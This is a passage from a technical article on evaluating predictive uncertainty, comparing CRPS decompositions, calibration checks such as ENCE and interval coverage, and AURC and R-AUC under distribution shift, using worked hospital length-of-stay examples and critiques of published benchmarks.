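| A | 0 | 0.067 | 1.195 | 1.128 |
| B | 0.363 | 0.067 | 1.195 | 1.491 |
| C | 0.013 | 0 | 1.195 | 1.208 |

The decomposition separates B's fault from C's. B has A's discrimination and a large miscalibration, while C has almost no miscalibration and no discrimination. (C's miscalibration isn't exactly zero because a mixture of easy and hard patients doesn't have a normal distribution.)

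Real models almost never produce the same forecast twice. Each pool then contains one case, the recalibrated forecast puts all its probability on that case's outcome, and the whole CRPS counts as miscalibration.

Hersbach's 2000 decomposition, which weather forecasters often use, avoids this by averaging over forecasts. In a 50-member ensemble, the stated probability of an outcome below the gap between the 10th and 11th lowest members is 20%. Hersbach compared this probability with how often outcomes fell below that gap, squared the difference, weighted it by the gap's average width and added up the results over all gaps. Because the comparison pools all the forecasts, spreads that are too wide on some days can partly offset spreads that are too narrow on others. He defined discrimination as the remainder, which can be negative.

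*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, by Arnold, Walz, Ziegel and Gneiting, instead recalibrates forecasts with a constraint on their order. One forecast is lower than another if, at every threshold, it gives at least as high a probability that the outcome will be at or below that threshold. The method replaces the forecasts with the unique set of distributions that has the lowest mean CRPS on the test set, under the condition that a lower forecast must receive a lower or equal distribution. This condition, called isotonicity, stops the method from simply matching every outcome. The resulting miscalibration and discrimination are never negative, and discrimination is zero for a forecaster who always issues the same distribution.

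One case study concerns one-day-ahead forecasts of 24-hour rainfall at Frankfurt Airport. A 52-member ensemble had a mean CRPS of 0.75 mm, which equals miscalibration (0.34 mm) minus discrimination (0.80 mm) plus outcome uncertainty (1.21 mm). Miscalibration was therefore nearly half the score. A slightly modified version of Hersbach's method gave a miscalibration of only 0.08 mm. Two other methods, which decompose the score separately at each threshold or quantile level, gave 0.16 and 0.18 mm.

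The isotonic value probably somewhat overestimates what recalibration could achieve on new data, because the method fits its distributions to the same outcomes used to score them. As an extreme example, if a test set has only two cases and the higher forecast goes with the higher outcome, the recalibrated forecasts are perfect and the whole CRPS counts as miscalibration.

Normal forecasts pose a similar difficulty. Two normal distributions with different spreads always cross, so neither is lower at every threshold. If few forecasts are comparable, the condition barely constrains the fit. To reduce this problem, Arnold and colleagues ignore crossings outside a range that contains all the outcomes. This helps when the predictions are far apart. For example, forecasts of 6 days with a spread of 2 and 9 days with a spread of 2.5 cross at −6 days, an impossible length of stay. But it doesn't help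 with two forecasts of 6 days with spreads of 1 and 3, because they cross at 6 days.

Miscalibration also includes every kind of systematic mistake, not just spreads of the wrong size. If a model's predictions are all too high by one spread, its expected CRPS rises by 0.27 spreads, more than the 0.23 that stating no spread at all would add.

Discrimination, which is about telling high outcomes from low ones, also differs from ranking quality in AURC, which is about telling large errors from small ones. In the weather simulation from the opening section, the ideal forecaster has a discrimination of 0.798 − 0.564 = 0.234, even though she can't rank her errors at all. Forecaster A ranks the patients as well as possible, but had a discrimination of only 0.067 when every patient had the same predicted stay.

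Arnold and colleagues found the same distinction on eight machine-learning datasets. One method they tested gives every neural network prediction a normal distribution with the same spread. It did surprisingly well on CRPS and had low miscalibration, although a constant spread does not indicate which predictions are worse. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly varies the network to obtain a distribution, had high discrimination but poor calibration.

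### Comparing spreads with errors directly

Levi and colleagues call a model calibrated if the mean squared error among all cases with the same stated variance equals that variance. Several methods test this or something close to it. The table gives the large-sample results for the four hospital forecasters.

| Check | Ideal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error ÷ mean predicted variance | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
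| Regression of squared error on variance: intercept | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 10 |
| Regression of squared error on variance: slope | 1 | 1 | 100 | undefined | −1 |
| Binned calibration error (ENCE) | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Variance of standardised errors | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 4.56 |
| Outcomes inside 90% intervals | 90% | 90% | 13% | 89% | 71% |

The ratio in the top row is the easiest to calculate, but D passes it even though its spreads are in exactly the wrong order. Pernot (2023) warns in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* that such averages are unreliable because spreads that are too wide can cancel out spreads that are too narrow.

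**Regression on the predicted variance.** The evaluator fits the line

squared error = a + b × predicted variance

by least squares. A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. The two numbers help to identify the fault. A slope of 100 with no intercept means that every spread is ten times too small, as with B. A slope of 1 with a positive intercept means that the model has left out a constant source of noise. A slope near 0 means that the stated variances have little to do with the errors.

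This check is noisy because squared errors vary widely. With 100 patients, the slope for forecaster A has a standard error of 0.23, even though her spreads are perfect. With 1,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.07, but a single 60-day error among the hard half would still raise the slope to about 1.9. If a model supplies only samples, the predicted variance must be estimated from them, which adds more noise.

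**Binned comparison.** Levi and colleagues sort the cases by stated spread and divide them into N bins of equal size. In each bin they calculate the root mean variance (RMV) and the root mean squared error (RMSE). The expected normalised calibration error is

ENCE = (1/N) × Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

with the sum running over the bins. A plot of RMSE against RMV shows where the spreads are wrong, which a single regression line may not.

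ENCE penalises overconfidence more than excessive width, whereas CRPS does the opposite. Halving every correct spread gives an ENCE of 1, and doubling every one gives 0.5. ENCE can exceed 1 only if the model is overconfident in some bin. Definitions of ENCE vary. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) compares variances instead of their square roots, so halving every spread gives 3.

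A more serious problem is that ENCE is never zero on real data, even for a perfect model. Chance makes the RMSE in each bin a little too high or too low, and the absolute value prevents these differences from cancelling. For normal errors, M test cases and N bins, a perfect model has an ENCE of roughly 0.56 × √(N/M). This agrees with Pernot's simulation, where perfectly calibrated data with 5,000 cases and 36 bins had an ENCE of about 5%. *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (2024) found that the constant depends on how the errors and spreads are distributed, so there is no universal value to compare a result with.

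Pernot solves this by calculating ENCE for several numbers of bins, N, plotting it against √N and extending the fitted line back to zero. A calibrated model should have an intercept near zero. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins for 13,885 predicted energies. When Pernot applied his method to the same data, the intercept was about 2%, so chance accounted for much of the reported error.

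Another known weakness of ENCE is that it gives C a perfect score. Levi and colleagues suggest also reporting the coefficient of variation of the spreads (their standard deviation divided by their mean). It is 0 for C but about 0.5 for A, B and D, so it can't distinguish useful variation from harmful variation. Lakara and colleagues combine it with ENCE in a single logarithmic score, which therefore has the same problem. The score also penalises a forecaster for stating a constant spread when all cases are equally hard.

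Changing the bins is a better way to expose C. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) notes that the same formula works if one groups the cases by an input feature instead of by stated spread. If age separates the easy patients from the hard ones, binning by age gives C an ENCE of 0.45, but the evaluator has to know which feature to use.

**Variance of standardised errors.** If the spreads are right, dividing each error by its spread gives values with a variance of 1. Pernot prefers this check to a comparison of averages because it pairs each error with its own spread, which is why D fails it. C still passes, because the variance is 0.2 for the easy patients and 1.8 for the hard ones, which averages to 1. Pernot also defines a binned version, which in his data was less sensitive than ENCE to a few very large errors with large stated spreads. Very small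 spreads are a greater problem. In a test set of 1,000 patients, one patient with a spread of 0.01 days and an error of 1 day adds about 10 to the overall variance.

**Interval coverage.** The evaluator counts how many outcomes fall inside the model's stated 90% intervals. The result is easy to explain and doesn't require errors to be normally distributed. Each miss counts once, however large it is, so a few extreme errors hardly affect the result, but it also doesn't show how bad the misses are.

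C's 90% intervals contain 89% of outcomes overall, but almost 100% of the easy ones and 78% of the hard ones. Checking several levels helps a little, since C's 50% intervals contain 63% of outcomes, but it isn't always enough. Levi and colleagues construct an example in which every outcome comes from the same normal distribution, while the forecaster states a Cauchy distribution with a random width. The widths carry no information, yet intervals at every level contain exactly the right share of outcomes. For this reason, they object to an earlier method by Kuleshov and colleagues, which adjusts the stated probabilities until the overall shares are correct and can make almost any set of forecasts pass.

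Coverage is also uncertain in small samples. With 100 cases, the observed coverage of a correct 90% interval has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Splitting the cases into ten groups to look for local failures raises the standard error to about 9 points in each group.

### What comparisons of the measures have found

In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026) compared 13 measures on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They trained an ensemble of five networks on each dataset and ranked the datasets by each measure. CRPS, the log score, the RMSE and average forecast width gave similar rankings. ENCE and several measures based on interval coverage formed another group, and the two groups' rankings of the real datasets were sometimes partly opposite. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because datasets that are hard to predict tend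 to have large errors, wide forecasts and a high CRPS, whether or not the spreads are right.

The disagreement matters more when someone tries to improve one model. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the real datasets. In nearly every case, at least one measure improved by more than 3% while another got worse by more than 3%. A researcher could therefore make almost any method look successful by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

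To find out which measures were right, they simulated predictions with known errors and then deliberately made the predictions worse. When they shrank every spread by 10%, the measures based on intervals or bins nearly always got worse by more than 3%, while CRPS and the other scoring rules generally did not. The CRPS result follows from the arithmetic above, which gives an expected change of only 0.3%. Percentage changes are also a poor way to judge the log score, because its zero point depends on the units. With a true spread of 1, shrinking the stated spread by 10% raises the expected log score by 0.8%. If the same quantity is expressed in units four times as large, the rise is 37%.

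In another test, Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every prediction by 0.9. Most of the scores improved, which they count as a mistake. However, they had made the predictions by adding random noise to the true values, and shrinking noisy predictions can make them more accurate. Here, shrinking lowers the mean squared error whenever the typical size of the true values is less than about 4.4 times the noise. The improved scores may therefore have been correct in some of these cases.

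Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE partly because it has no settings to choose, although the user must choose the number of bins. They saw little change between 7 and 15 bins, but by Pernot's square-root rule the ENCE of a well-calibrated model would rise by nearly half over that range. They also classify ENCE as a measure of accuracy as well as uncertainty, but doubling all the errors and all the spreads leaves it unchanged, which makes it more useful for checking whether stated uncertainty has the right size.

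The other measure that did well in their tests, the coverage width-based criterion, is harder to recommend. It equals the average interval width when coverage reaches the target, and multiplies that width by a penalty when coverage falls short. With their settings and a 95% target, the penalty factor jumps from 1 to about 2 as coverage falls from 95% to 94.9%. A perfectly calibrated model's coverage falls below the target about half the time by chance, and each time the model incurs the penalty.

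*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* reached a different conclusion from a smaller comparison. It tested AUSE, the log score, rank correlation and a calibration error that compares stated with observed probabilities at many levels, much as interval coverage does. The calibration error was the easiest to interpret and stabilized fastest as the test set grew, and AUSE was the second most stable. But a stable calibration error can still be uninformative about individual cases, as the example by Levi and colleagues shows.

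One dataset shows that a model can rank its uncertainties well and still get their size wrong. Each outcome lay near one of two curves, chosen at random. An ensemble of networks predicted the average of the curves, with a wide spread where they were far apart. Its AUSE was nearly perfect, at 0.007, because the spreads tracked the errors closely. But its calibration error was 0.023, about thirteen times that of a network that had learned both curves. That network had a much worse AUSE, 0.58.

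The study also advises against using the rank correlation between spreads and absolute errors, because it was near zero on large test sets. That advice looks doubtful. On a dataset where the noise varied smoothly with the input, the reported rank correlation between the true spreads and the absolute errors was 0.03. The noise formula implies an ordinary correlation of 0.63 between their logarithms, so the rank correlation should be substantial too. The low value seems more likely to come from a calculation error than from a flaw in the measure.

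Both comparisons suggest using test sets of roughly a thousand cases. Wibbeke and colleagues found that results became consistent at 500 to 1,000 cases with about ten bins, and *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* found that all four of its measures converged by about 1,000 cases.

Even in larger studies, the best method can depend on the measure. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) estimated blood pressure from an optical pulse signal and found that the best method changed with the measure and with the scale of the check, which ranged from the whole test set down to small bins. A related *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) recommends local checks for this reason, along with a measure of sharpness.

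CRPS is a particularly poor substitute for these checks when training data are scarce. *TabReliBench* (2026), a benchmark of models for tabular data, found that errors in interval coverage were most strongly associated with the size of the training set and the number of training cases per feature. It advises developers to measure coverage directly, especially when there are few cases per feature, instead of inferring it from accuracy or a normalised CRPS. It gives the same advice about the probability that each forecast assigned to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

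## How can AURC mislead under distribution shift?

Researchers usually test uncertainty under distribution shift on both familiar data, which resemble the training set, and shifted data, which don't. Models tend to make more errors on the shifted data. AURC then depends on how the researchers combine the two datasets and how many errors the shift adds, as well as on how well the uncertainty score ranks errors. It also ignores the threshold a deployed system would be using when the shift occurred.

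### Pooling familiar and shifted data

Suppose half of a test set comes from the surgical wards where a hospital developed a classifier, and the other half from a geriatric ward. The classifier gets 10% of the surgical cases wrong and 50% of the geriatric ones. Consider two uncertainty scores for it. The "ward score" is higher for every geriatric patient than for any surgical patient, and otherwise random. The "error score" is highest for half of the errors in each group, and ranks all the remaining cases at random, regardless of ward.

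With the ward score, the system accepts only surgical cases up to a coverage of one half, so the selective risk is 0.10. At a higher coverage c, the selective risk is (0.05 + 0.5(c − 0.5))/c = 0.5 − 0.2/c. The area under the curve is 0.05 + 0.25 − 0.2 ln 2 = 0.161. Ranking all the patients at random would give 0.30.

| Test data | AURC of the ward score | AURC of the error score |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical only | 0.100 | 0.054 |
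| Geriatric only | 0.500 | 0.356 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 0.161 | 0.186 |

The error score has a better AURC than the ward score on each ward but a worse one on the pooled data. The ward score does well on the pooled data only because it separates the wards, which have very different error rates. Failure AUROC barely distinguishes the two scores on the pooled data, at 0.74 for the ward score and 0.75 for the error score. Computing AURC separately for each ward exposes the problem, because the ward score's AURC then equals that ward's error rate, as it would for a random order.

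Pooled AURC is still the right test for some users. If the hospital's patients do arrive in equal numbers from the two wards, and doctors can review half of them, the error rate among accepted cases is 10% with the ward score and 18% with the error score, so sending every geriatric patient to a doctor is sensible. If doctors can review only a fifth of the patients, the error score is better, with an error rate of 18% against 25% for the ward score. The two risk-coverage curves cross at a coverage of about 62%.

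However, a benchmark's designer chooses the proportions of the mixture, and they have to match those in use. If only a tenth of the patients are geriatric, the pooled AURC is 0.102 for the ward score and 0.078 for the error score, so the order reverses.

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) argued for pooling familiar and shifted data when they released a benchmark of weather, translation and driving data, mostly from the technology company Yandex. They point out that a model may predict some shifted cases well and some rare familiar cases badly, and that nobody knows in advance which cases will be shifted when the model is in use. These are reasons to include shifted data in a test, but not to leave out separate results for familiar and shifted data. Judging by the reported averages, about half of the weather test cases are shifted, but only about a fifth of the driving ones.

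Their weather results also show that the score that is best at spotting shift isn't always the best at finding errors in pooled data. They trained an ensemble of ten models to predict precipitation type in tropical, dry and mild climates. The shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates at a different time of year. Accuracy was 68% on familiar data and 47% on shifted data. A score based on disagreement within the ensemble separated familiar from shifted data with an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.66 for the ensemble's ordinary confidence. But on the pooled data, ordinary confidence was slightly better at finding wrong predictions.

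This is partly because the error rates, 32% and 53%, are much closer together than in the hospital example. A score that perfectly separated the two halves of the weather data but ordered each half at random would close only 23% of the AURC gap between a random and a perfect order, compared with 56% for the ward score. Pooling is therefore most misleading when the shift causes a large loss of accuracy.

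### Lost accuracy and lost ranking

AURC rises with the error rate as well as with worse uncertainty estimates, so comparing it before and after a shift does not by itself show how much the uncertainty has deteriorated. The error score's AURC is more than six times as high on the geriatric ward as on the surgical wards, although its failure AUROC is 0.75 on both.

Malinin and colleagues use a slightly different curve, the error-retention curve. They replace the model's predictions with the true answers, starting with the most uncertain ones, and plot the average error over all cases against the share of predictions retained. A rejected case therefore counts as zero error, as in the generalized risk behind AUGRC. The area under the curve is called R-AUC, and lower is better.

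They draw two baselines beside each curve. The first replaces predictions in a random order. Replacing a tenth of them removes a tenth of the error on average, so the curve is a straight line and the area is half the model's average error. The second uses the ideal order, which replaces the predictions with the largest errors first. For the pooled hospital data, the random area is 0.150 and the ideal one 0.045. The ward score has an area of 0.100 and the error score 0.0975, so the error score is slightly better by R-AUC, whereas the ward score is better by AURC.

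R-AUC assumes that the person who takes over a rejected case is always right. This assumption is strong under shift because cases that are unusual for the model may also be hard for a doctor.

Malinin and colleagues warn that these curves can depend more on accuracy than on the quality of the uncertainty estimates, especially when most errors are of similar size. If every prediction has the same error, no ordering is better than any other. AURC has the same limitation. Malinin and colleagues add that in regression, once the evaluator has replaced the large systematic errors, random noise in the outcomes dominates the remaining error.

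The random baseline helps separate the two influences. The table below compares it with the reported R-AUC for three pairs of models. The first two pairs come from the original benchmark, and the third comes from *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022), which added data on ships and brain scans. The random values are calculated here as half of each model's average error.

| Task and error measure | Model | Random order | Reported R-AUC |
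|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (100 minus a quality score) | Single | 36.6 | 34.8 |
| | Ensemble | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Vehicle paths (corrected negative log-likelihood) | Behavioural cloning | 32.6 | 10.6 |
| | Deep imitative | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| Ship power (squared error, in 100,000 kW²) | Neural ensemble | 10.2 | 4.20 |
| | Symbolic ensemble | 7.2 | 4.41 |

The translation models were trained mainly on news and parliamentary text, and about half of their test sentences came from Reddit. Their R-AUC is only about 5% below the random value, so the uncertainty estimates lower it very little. The ensemble's R-AUC is 0.23 lower than the single model's, but its random value is also 0.22 lower, so nearly all of the improvement comes from better translations. Someone who saw only R-AUC could easily attribute the improvement to better uncertainty estimates.

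The driving models predict where nearby vehicles will go over the next five seconds. They were trained on dry days in Moscow, and the shifted test scenes came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Of the two ensembles, the behavioural cloning one had the larger average error but a much smaller R-AUC. Malinin and colleagues conclude that its uncertainty is more informative, and the random baselines support this, since its R-AUC is 32% of the random value, against 53% for the other ensemble. Although its uncertainty score ranks errors well, it barely separates shifted scenes from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.52, which is the opposite of the ward score's behaviour.

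The ship models estimate engine power under simulated conditions that include combinations rarely met at sea. The symbolic ensemble is based on a proprietary model from DeepSea, a company that uses such models to optimise cargo ship routes. The neural ensemble's mean squared error is 40% larger than the symbolic ensemble's, but its R-AUC is slightly better because more of its large errors come with high uncertainty. This is useful if someone can check the uncertain predictions. The symbolic ensemble is the better choice for a route planner that must use every prediction.

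For right-or-wrong predictions, failure AUROC can be calculated from R-AUC and accuracy using the AUGRC formula. On the pooled precipitation data, R-AUC was 0.180 for a single model and 0.164 for the ensemble, while accuracy rose from 55.5% to 57.3%. These figures imply that failure AUROC rose from about 0.67 to 0.70. If only accuracy had improved, R-AUC would have fallen to about 0.171, so better ranking accounts for nearly half of the drop in R-AUC.

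Malinin and colleagues proposed another measure, F1-AUC, to reduce the influence of accuracy and noise. They first define an acceptable prediction, such as a temperature within one degree of the truth. At each coverage they calculate

F1 = 2 × (acceptable predictions accepted) / (predictions accepted + acceptable predictions)

and they average this over all coverages. Higher is better. It was on this measure that ordinary confidence beat ensemble disagreement in the weather test (0.582 against 0.569). The comparison is fair because both scores belong to the same ensemble, with the same errors.

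F1-AUC is much less suitable for comparing models of different accuracy, or one model before and after a shift. Traub and colleagues object that the score falls as accuracy rises above about 56%. With a perfect ranking, F1-AUC is 0.71 at an accuracy of 56%, 0.65 at 90% and 0.61 at 100%. This happens because F1 penalises rejecting acceptable predictions, and a very accurate model has to reject many of them at low coverage. A model that lost a third of its accuracy on a new ward could therefore appear to have improved.

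*Shifts 2.0* reports separate results on familiar and shifted data for models that mark multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans and give each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) an uncertainty score. The training scans came from hospitals in France and the Netherlands. An ensemble of five networks scored 51% for overlap with the experts' markings on scans from Ljubljana and 58% on those from Lausanne. Its R-AUC was 4.7 for Ljubljana and 7.4 for Lausanne. The ensemble was more accurate on the Lausanne scans, so lost accuracy can't explain its worse R-AUC there.

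In one comparison on the Ljubljana scans, better ranking outweighed worse accuracy. Running a network several times with random parts switched off lowered its overlap score from 48% to 45%, but improved R-AUC from 8.8 to 6.8. Malinin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the uncertainty that appears as disagreement between the runs. This is plausible, but the comparison also changed the formula for the uncertainty score, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the repeated runs.

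### Studies with and without fixed accuracy

The simplest way to keep accuracy out of a comparison is to calculate several uncertainty scores for one trained model. This isn't always possible, because some methods need their own training procedure, and training changes which answers are wrong. Traub and colleagues cite Jäger and colleagues, who introduced the FD-Shifts benchmark for failure detection in 2023 and argue that accuracy and ranking need to be evaluated together because the choice of confidence score generally affects the classifier.

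Gogulapati trained one network on CIFAR-10 and compared five scores on the same 10,000 test images, 708 of which the network got wrong. Accuracy was therefore fixed, and AURC could differ only because the scores ordered the errors differently. AURC was 0.0086 for the entropy of the predicted classes and 0.0185 for a score based on how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of its predicted class. Adding this distance to a combination of confidence and entropy raised AURC from 0.0086 to 0.0136. Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* tested only ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the results don't show which score would be best under shift. Distance-based scores are popular for detecting unfamiliar inputs and might do better there.

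Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, tested a much wider range of shifts but did not hold accuracy fixed. They gave SAM2, a model that outlines the object a user clicks on, a new output stage that assigns an uncertainty to each pixel. They trained this version, Bayes-SAM2, on frames from one video dataset. Their own method, RUAC, also trains on images that two other networks have recoloured and warped to make the task harder. They tested both models on 23 datasets not used in training, including street scenes, microscope images and aerial photographs of buildings.

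Mean AURC was 0.092 for RUAC and 0.102 for Bayes-SAM2, and RUAC was better on 19 of the 23 datasets. Such a consistent difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). The difference in means also seems larger than the variation between training runs. In two sets of shorter runs, models trained with the same settings had AURCs of 0.107 and 0.111.

But RUAC also drew better outlines. Its average score for overlap and boundaries was 81.6, against 79.9 for Bayes-SAM2, so its shortfall from a perfect 100 was 9% smaller. Its AURC was 10% lower. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because AURC may use a different measure of error, but they are close enough that better accuracy could account for most of the improvement in AURC.

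Zhou and colleagues nevertheless call the improvement "orthogonal to accuracy gains" because RUAC has a lower risk at the same coverage. That doesn't follow, because if two models rank their errors equally well, the more accurate one will usually have the lower risk at every coverage. Their significance tests include one measure that depends only on ranking, the failure AUROC for whole outlines. It was 0.971 for RUAC and 0.966 for Bayes-SAM2, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.22). They say that their method aims to improve the uncertainty of individual pixels, and that this measure averages it away.

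Other results in the study suggest that accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Training on images with random noise raised the outline score from 79.9 to 80.8 but worsened AURC from 0.102 to 0.112, so ranking clearly matters on these datasets. Zhou and colleagues also used the uncertainty to delete doubtful fragments from each outline, which improved RUAC's outlines on 17 of the 23 datasets and worsened Bayes-SAM2's on 14. The average changes were tiny (a gain of 0.09 points for RUAC and a loss of 0.28 for Bayes-SAM2), but each compares a model with itself, so differences in accuracy between the models can't explain them. RUAC's pixel uncertainty is probably better, but the AURC figures don't measure how much better.

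### Keeping an old threshold

Calculating AURC amounts to choosing new thresholds for every test set. A deployed system usually keeps a threshold chosen on earlier data, which can accept a very different share of cases after the data shifts.

Suppose a classifier's uncertainty scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on familiar data, and it has a 0.4u chance of being wrong on a case with score u. The overall error rate is 20%, and the selective risk at coverage c is 0.2c, so AURC is 0.10. The hospital accepts every case with a score up to 0.5. The table shows the results of three invented shifts. The first two change only the sizes of the scores, while the errors and their order stay the same.

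| Data | AURC | Coverage at the old threshold | Selective risk at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.10 | 50% | 10% |
| Every score halves | 0.10 | 100% | 20% |
| Every score becomes its square root | 0.10 | 25% | 5% |
| Scores stay the same, errors double | 0.20 | 50% | 20% |

When the scores halve, no case exceeds the threshold, so the doctors review nobody and the number of unchecked wrong predictions rises from 50 to 200 per 1,000 patients. AURC, AUGRC and failure AUROC don't change. If the error rate also fell by a quarter, AURC would improve to 0.075, but the selective risk would still rise from 10% to 15%. When the scores become their square roots, the accepted cases are safer, but the doctors review three-quarters of the patients instead of half.

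A hospital could avoid both problems by reviewing a fixed share of patients instead of using a fixed threshold. If doctors always check the most uncertain half of each day's patients, the selective risk stays at 10% in the first two shifts. AURC describes this kind of user well. The hospital can also watch for a change in coverage without knowing the outcomes. This would reveal the first two shifts but not the third, in which the scores do not change but the errors double.

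A fixed threshold works well when the data don't change, as Gogulapati's experiment shows. He used 1,000 labelled images to choose thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%. For each candidate threshold, he calculated an upper confidence bound on that error rate, making the bounds stricter to allow for the 315 rules he was testing. The entropy threshold he chose accepted 846 images, 15 of which were misclassified, giving a bound of 4.0%. On the test set, it accepted 84.8% of the images, and 2.1% of those were misclassified.

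The guarantee holds only if later images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The network's error rate on all the test images was 7.1%, so if a shift made it more confident about every image without adding errors, the old threshold could accept them all and miss the 5% target. Gogulapati says his guarantees don't extend to shifted data, and leaves testing the old thresholds on corrupted images to future work.

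This problem occurred in the segmentation study by Zhou and colleagues. They also measured how often a model was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain about a patch of an image, using the same three uncertainty thresholds on every dataset. The figure for RUAC was 82% on the dataset it had trained on and averaged 64% on the 23 others. On PIDRay, which contains X-ray images of luggage, it was only 15%. Yet failure AUROC for individual pixels stayed above 0.7 there, so the uncertainty still ranked errors reasonably well. Uncertainty had risen across most of the image, including the parts that RUAC got right.

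Zhou and colleagues regard such caution as desirable where safety is critical. It reduces the risk of accepting a bad prediction, but if the thresholds reject nearly everything, the system saves its users little work. Different thresholds might make the model useful on these images, since its ranking is still informative.

Choosing new thresholds with a guarantee requires labelled cases from the new setting. Gogulapati's results suggest how many are needed, although they come from one network on an easy dataset. With 250 labelled images, he could guarantee the 5% target for entropy while accepting 71% of the test images, compared with 85% with 1,000. For the distance score, 250 images were too few to guarantee the target at any threshold.

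## How can CRPS mislead under distribution shift?

CRPS is an average of per-case scores, so a model that beats another on both familiar and shifted data also beats it on any mixture of the two. This isn't always true of AURC, as the two hospital wards showed. But CRPS combines the size of the errors and the quality of the stated spreads into one number, and a shift usually changes both. Cases with large errors also contribute more to the average, and the score doesn't show whether a model has become overconfident or too cautious.

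### Harder cases or worse spreads?

Suppose a model's errors on the surgical wards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 day, and the model predicts that standard deviation correctly. Its expected CRPS is 0.564 days. On the geriatric ward, the standard deviation of its errors triples. If its predicted standard deviation triples too, the model remains perfectly calibrated, but its CRPS rises to 1.693. If its predicted standard deviation stays at 1 day, its 90% intervals contain only 42% of outcomes, and its CRPS rises to 1.959. Even in this overconfident case, 81% of the rise comes from the larger errors and would have occurred with perfect calibration.

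CRPS can also improve while the spreads get worse. If the errors halved on a new ward and the stated spread stayed at 1 day, CRPS would fall from 0.564 to 0.328, although the spreads would be twice as wide as they should be.

Researchers sometimes judge robustness by how much a score changes between familiar and shifted data, which favours models that were poor to begin with. Suppose a second model is calibrated but has errors with a spread of 3 days on every ward. Its CRPS stays at 1.693 days under the shift, whereas that of the calibrated version of the first model rises by 1.128 days. Yet the second model is no better on the geriatric ward, and its CRPS is three times as high on the surgical ones. Dividing the two scores instead of subtracting them is misleading in the same way. Comparing the models' scores on the same shifted cases is safer.

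### Skill scores and decompositions

A skill score adjusts for difficulty by comparing the model with a simple reference forecast on the same cases:

skill = 1 − (mean CRPS of the model / mean CRPS of the reference)

The skill score is 100% for a perfect forecast, 0% for one as good as the reference, and negative for a worse one. A natural reference gives every patient the overall distribution of stays on their ward. Suppose stays are normally distributed, with a spread of 4 days on the surgical wards and 6 days on the geriatric ward. The table gives the first model's skill score and the parts of its CRPS from the decomposition described earlier.

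| | Surgical | Geriatric, spreads triple | Geriatric, spreads unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CRPS | 0.564 | 1.693 | 1.959 |
| Skill score | 75% | 50% | 42% |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 | 0.266 |
| Discrimination | 1.693 | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 2.257 | 3.385 | 3.385 |

The skill score falls from 75% to 50% even if the model stays calibrated, because the model can predict a smaller share of the variation between geriatric patients. The skill score therefore measures how useful the model still is on the new ward, but it doesn't measure the quality of the spreads separately.

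Skill also depends heavily on the reference. Suppose geriatric stays are 9 days longer on average, and the evaluator keeps using the surgical distribution as the reference. The reference then scores so badly that the calibrated model's skill comes out at 77%, as if the shift had slightly improved the model. The reference should come from the new setting, or at least be the same for all the models being compared.

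Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, warn that skill scores are in general improper, even when they use a proper score. For example, suppose a forecaster believes that a patient has a 50% chance of staying more than a week, while the reference forecast is 10%. The reference's squared penalty is 0.81 if the patient does and 0.01 if not. Dividing the forecaster's penalty by the reference's therefore gives 81 times as much weight to the penalty when the patient leaves within a week, so the forecaster gets the best expected result by stating about 1%. When the evaluator instead divides one average penalty by the other over a large test set, this incentive almost disappears, because no single case affects the denominator much.

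Dividing by a number fixed in advance avoids the problem. *TabReliBench* divides CRPS by the standard deviation of the outcomes in the training data, which makes scores easier to compare across datasets with different units. But if one model is tested on both familiar and shifted cases, the divisor is the same for both, so dividing by it doesn't adjust for a harder test set.

The benchmark's results also show how much CRPS depends on the data. Across 81 regression datasets, most of the variation in the pretrained models' normalised CRPS came from differences between datasets, and the models' averages were close together. Features of the training data, especially how strongly the inputs were related to the outcome, helped predict whether the models would score well or badly on a dataset, but were much less useful for predicting errors in interval coverage. The benchmark split each dataset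 at random, so these differences are not effects of shift, but they give reason to expect CRPS to change between two test sets because of factors unrelated to calibration.

Decomposing CRPS more directly separates errors in the predicted spreads from the difficulty of the data. In the table, miscalibration is zero if the spreads triple and 0.266 days if they don't. Miscalibration is also in days, so the same relative mistake gives a larger value on harder data. Dividing it by the score after recalibration removes this effect of scale. Here that gives 16% (0.266/1.693), and spreads three times too small would give the same 16% at any scale.

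The evaluator should decompose the score separately for each dataset, because a forecaster gets credit on pooled data for telling the datasets apart. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of surgical and geriatric patients, and a forecaster gives every patient the overall distribution for their ward. The forecaster's discrimination is 1.02 days on the pooled data but zero on each ward.

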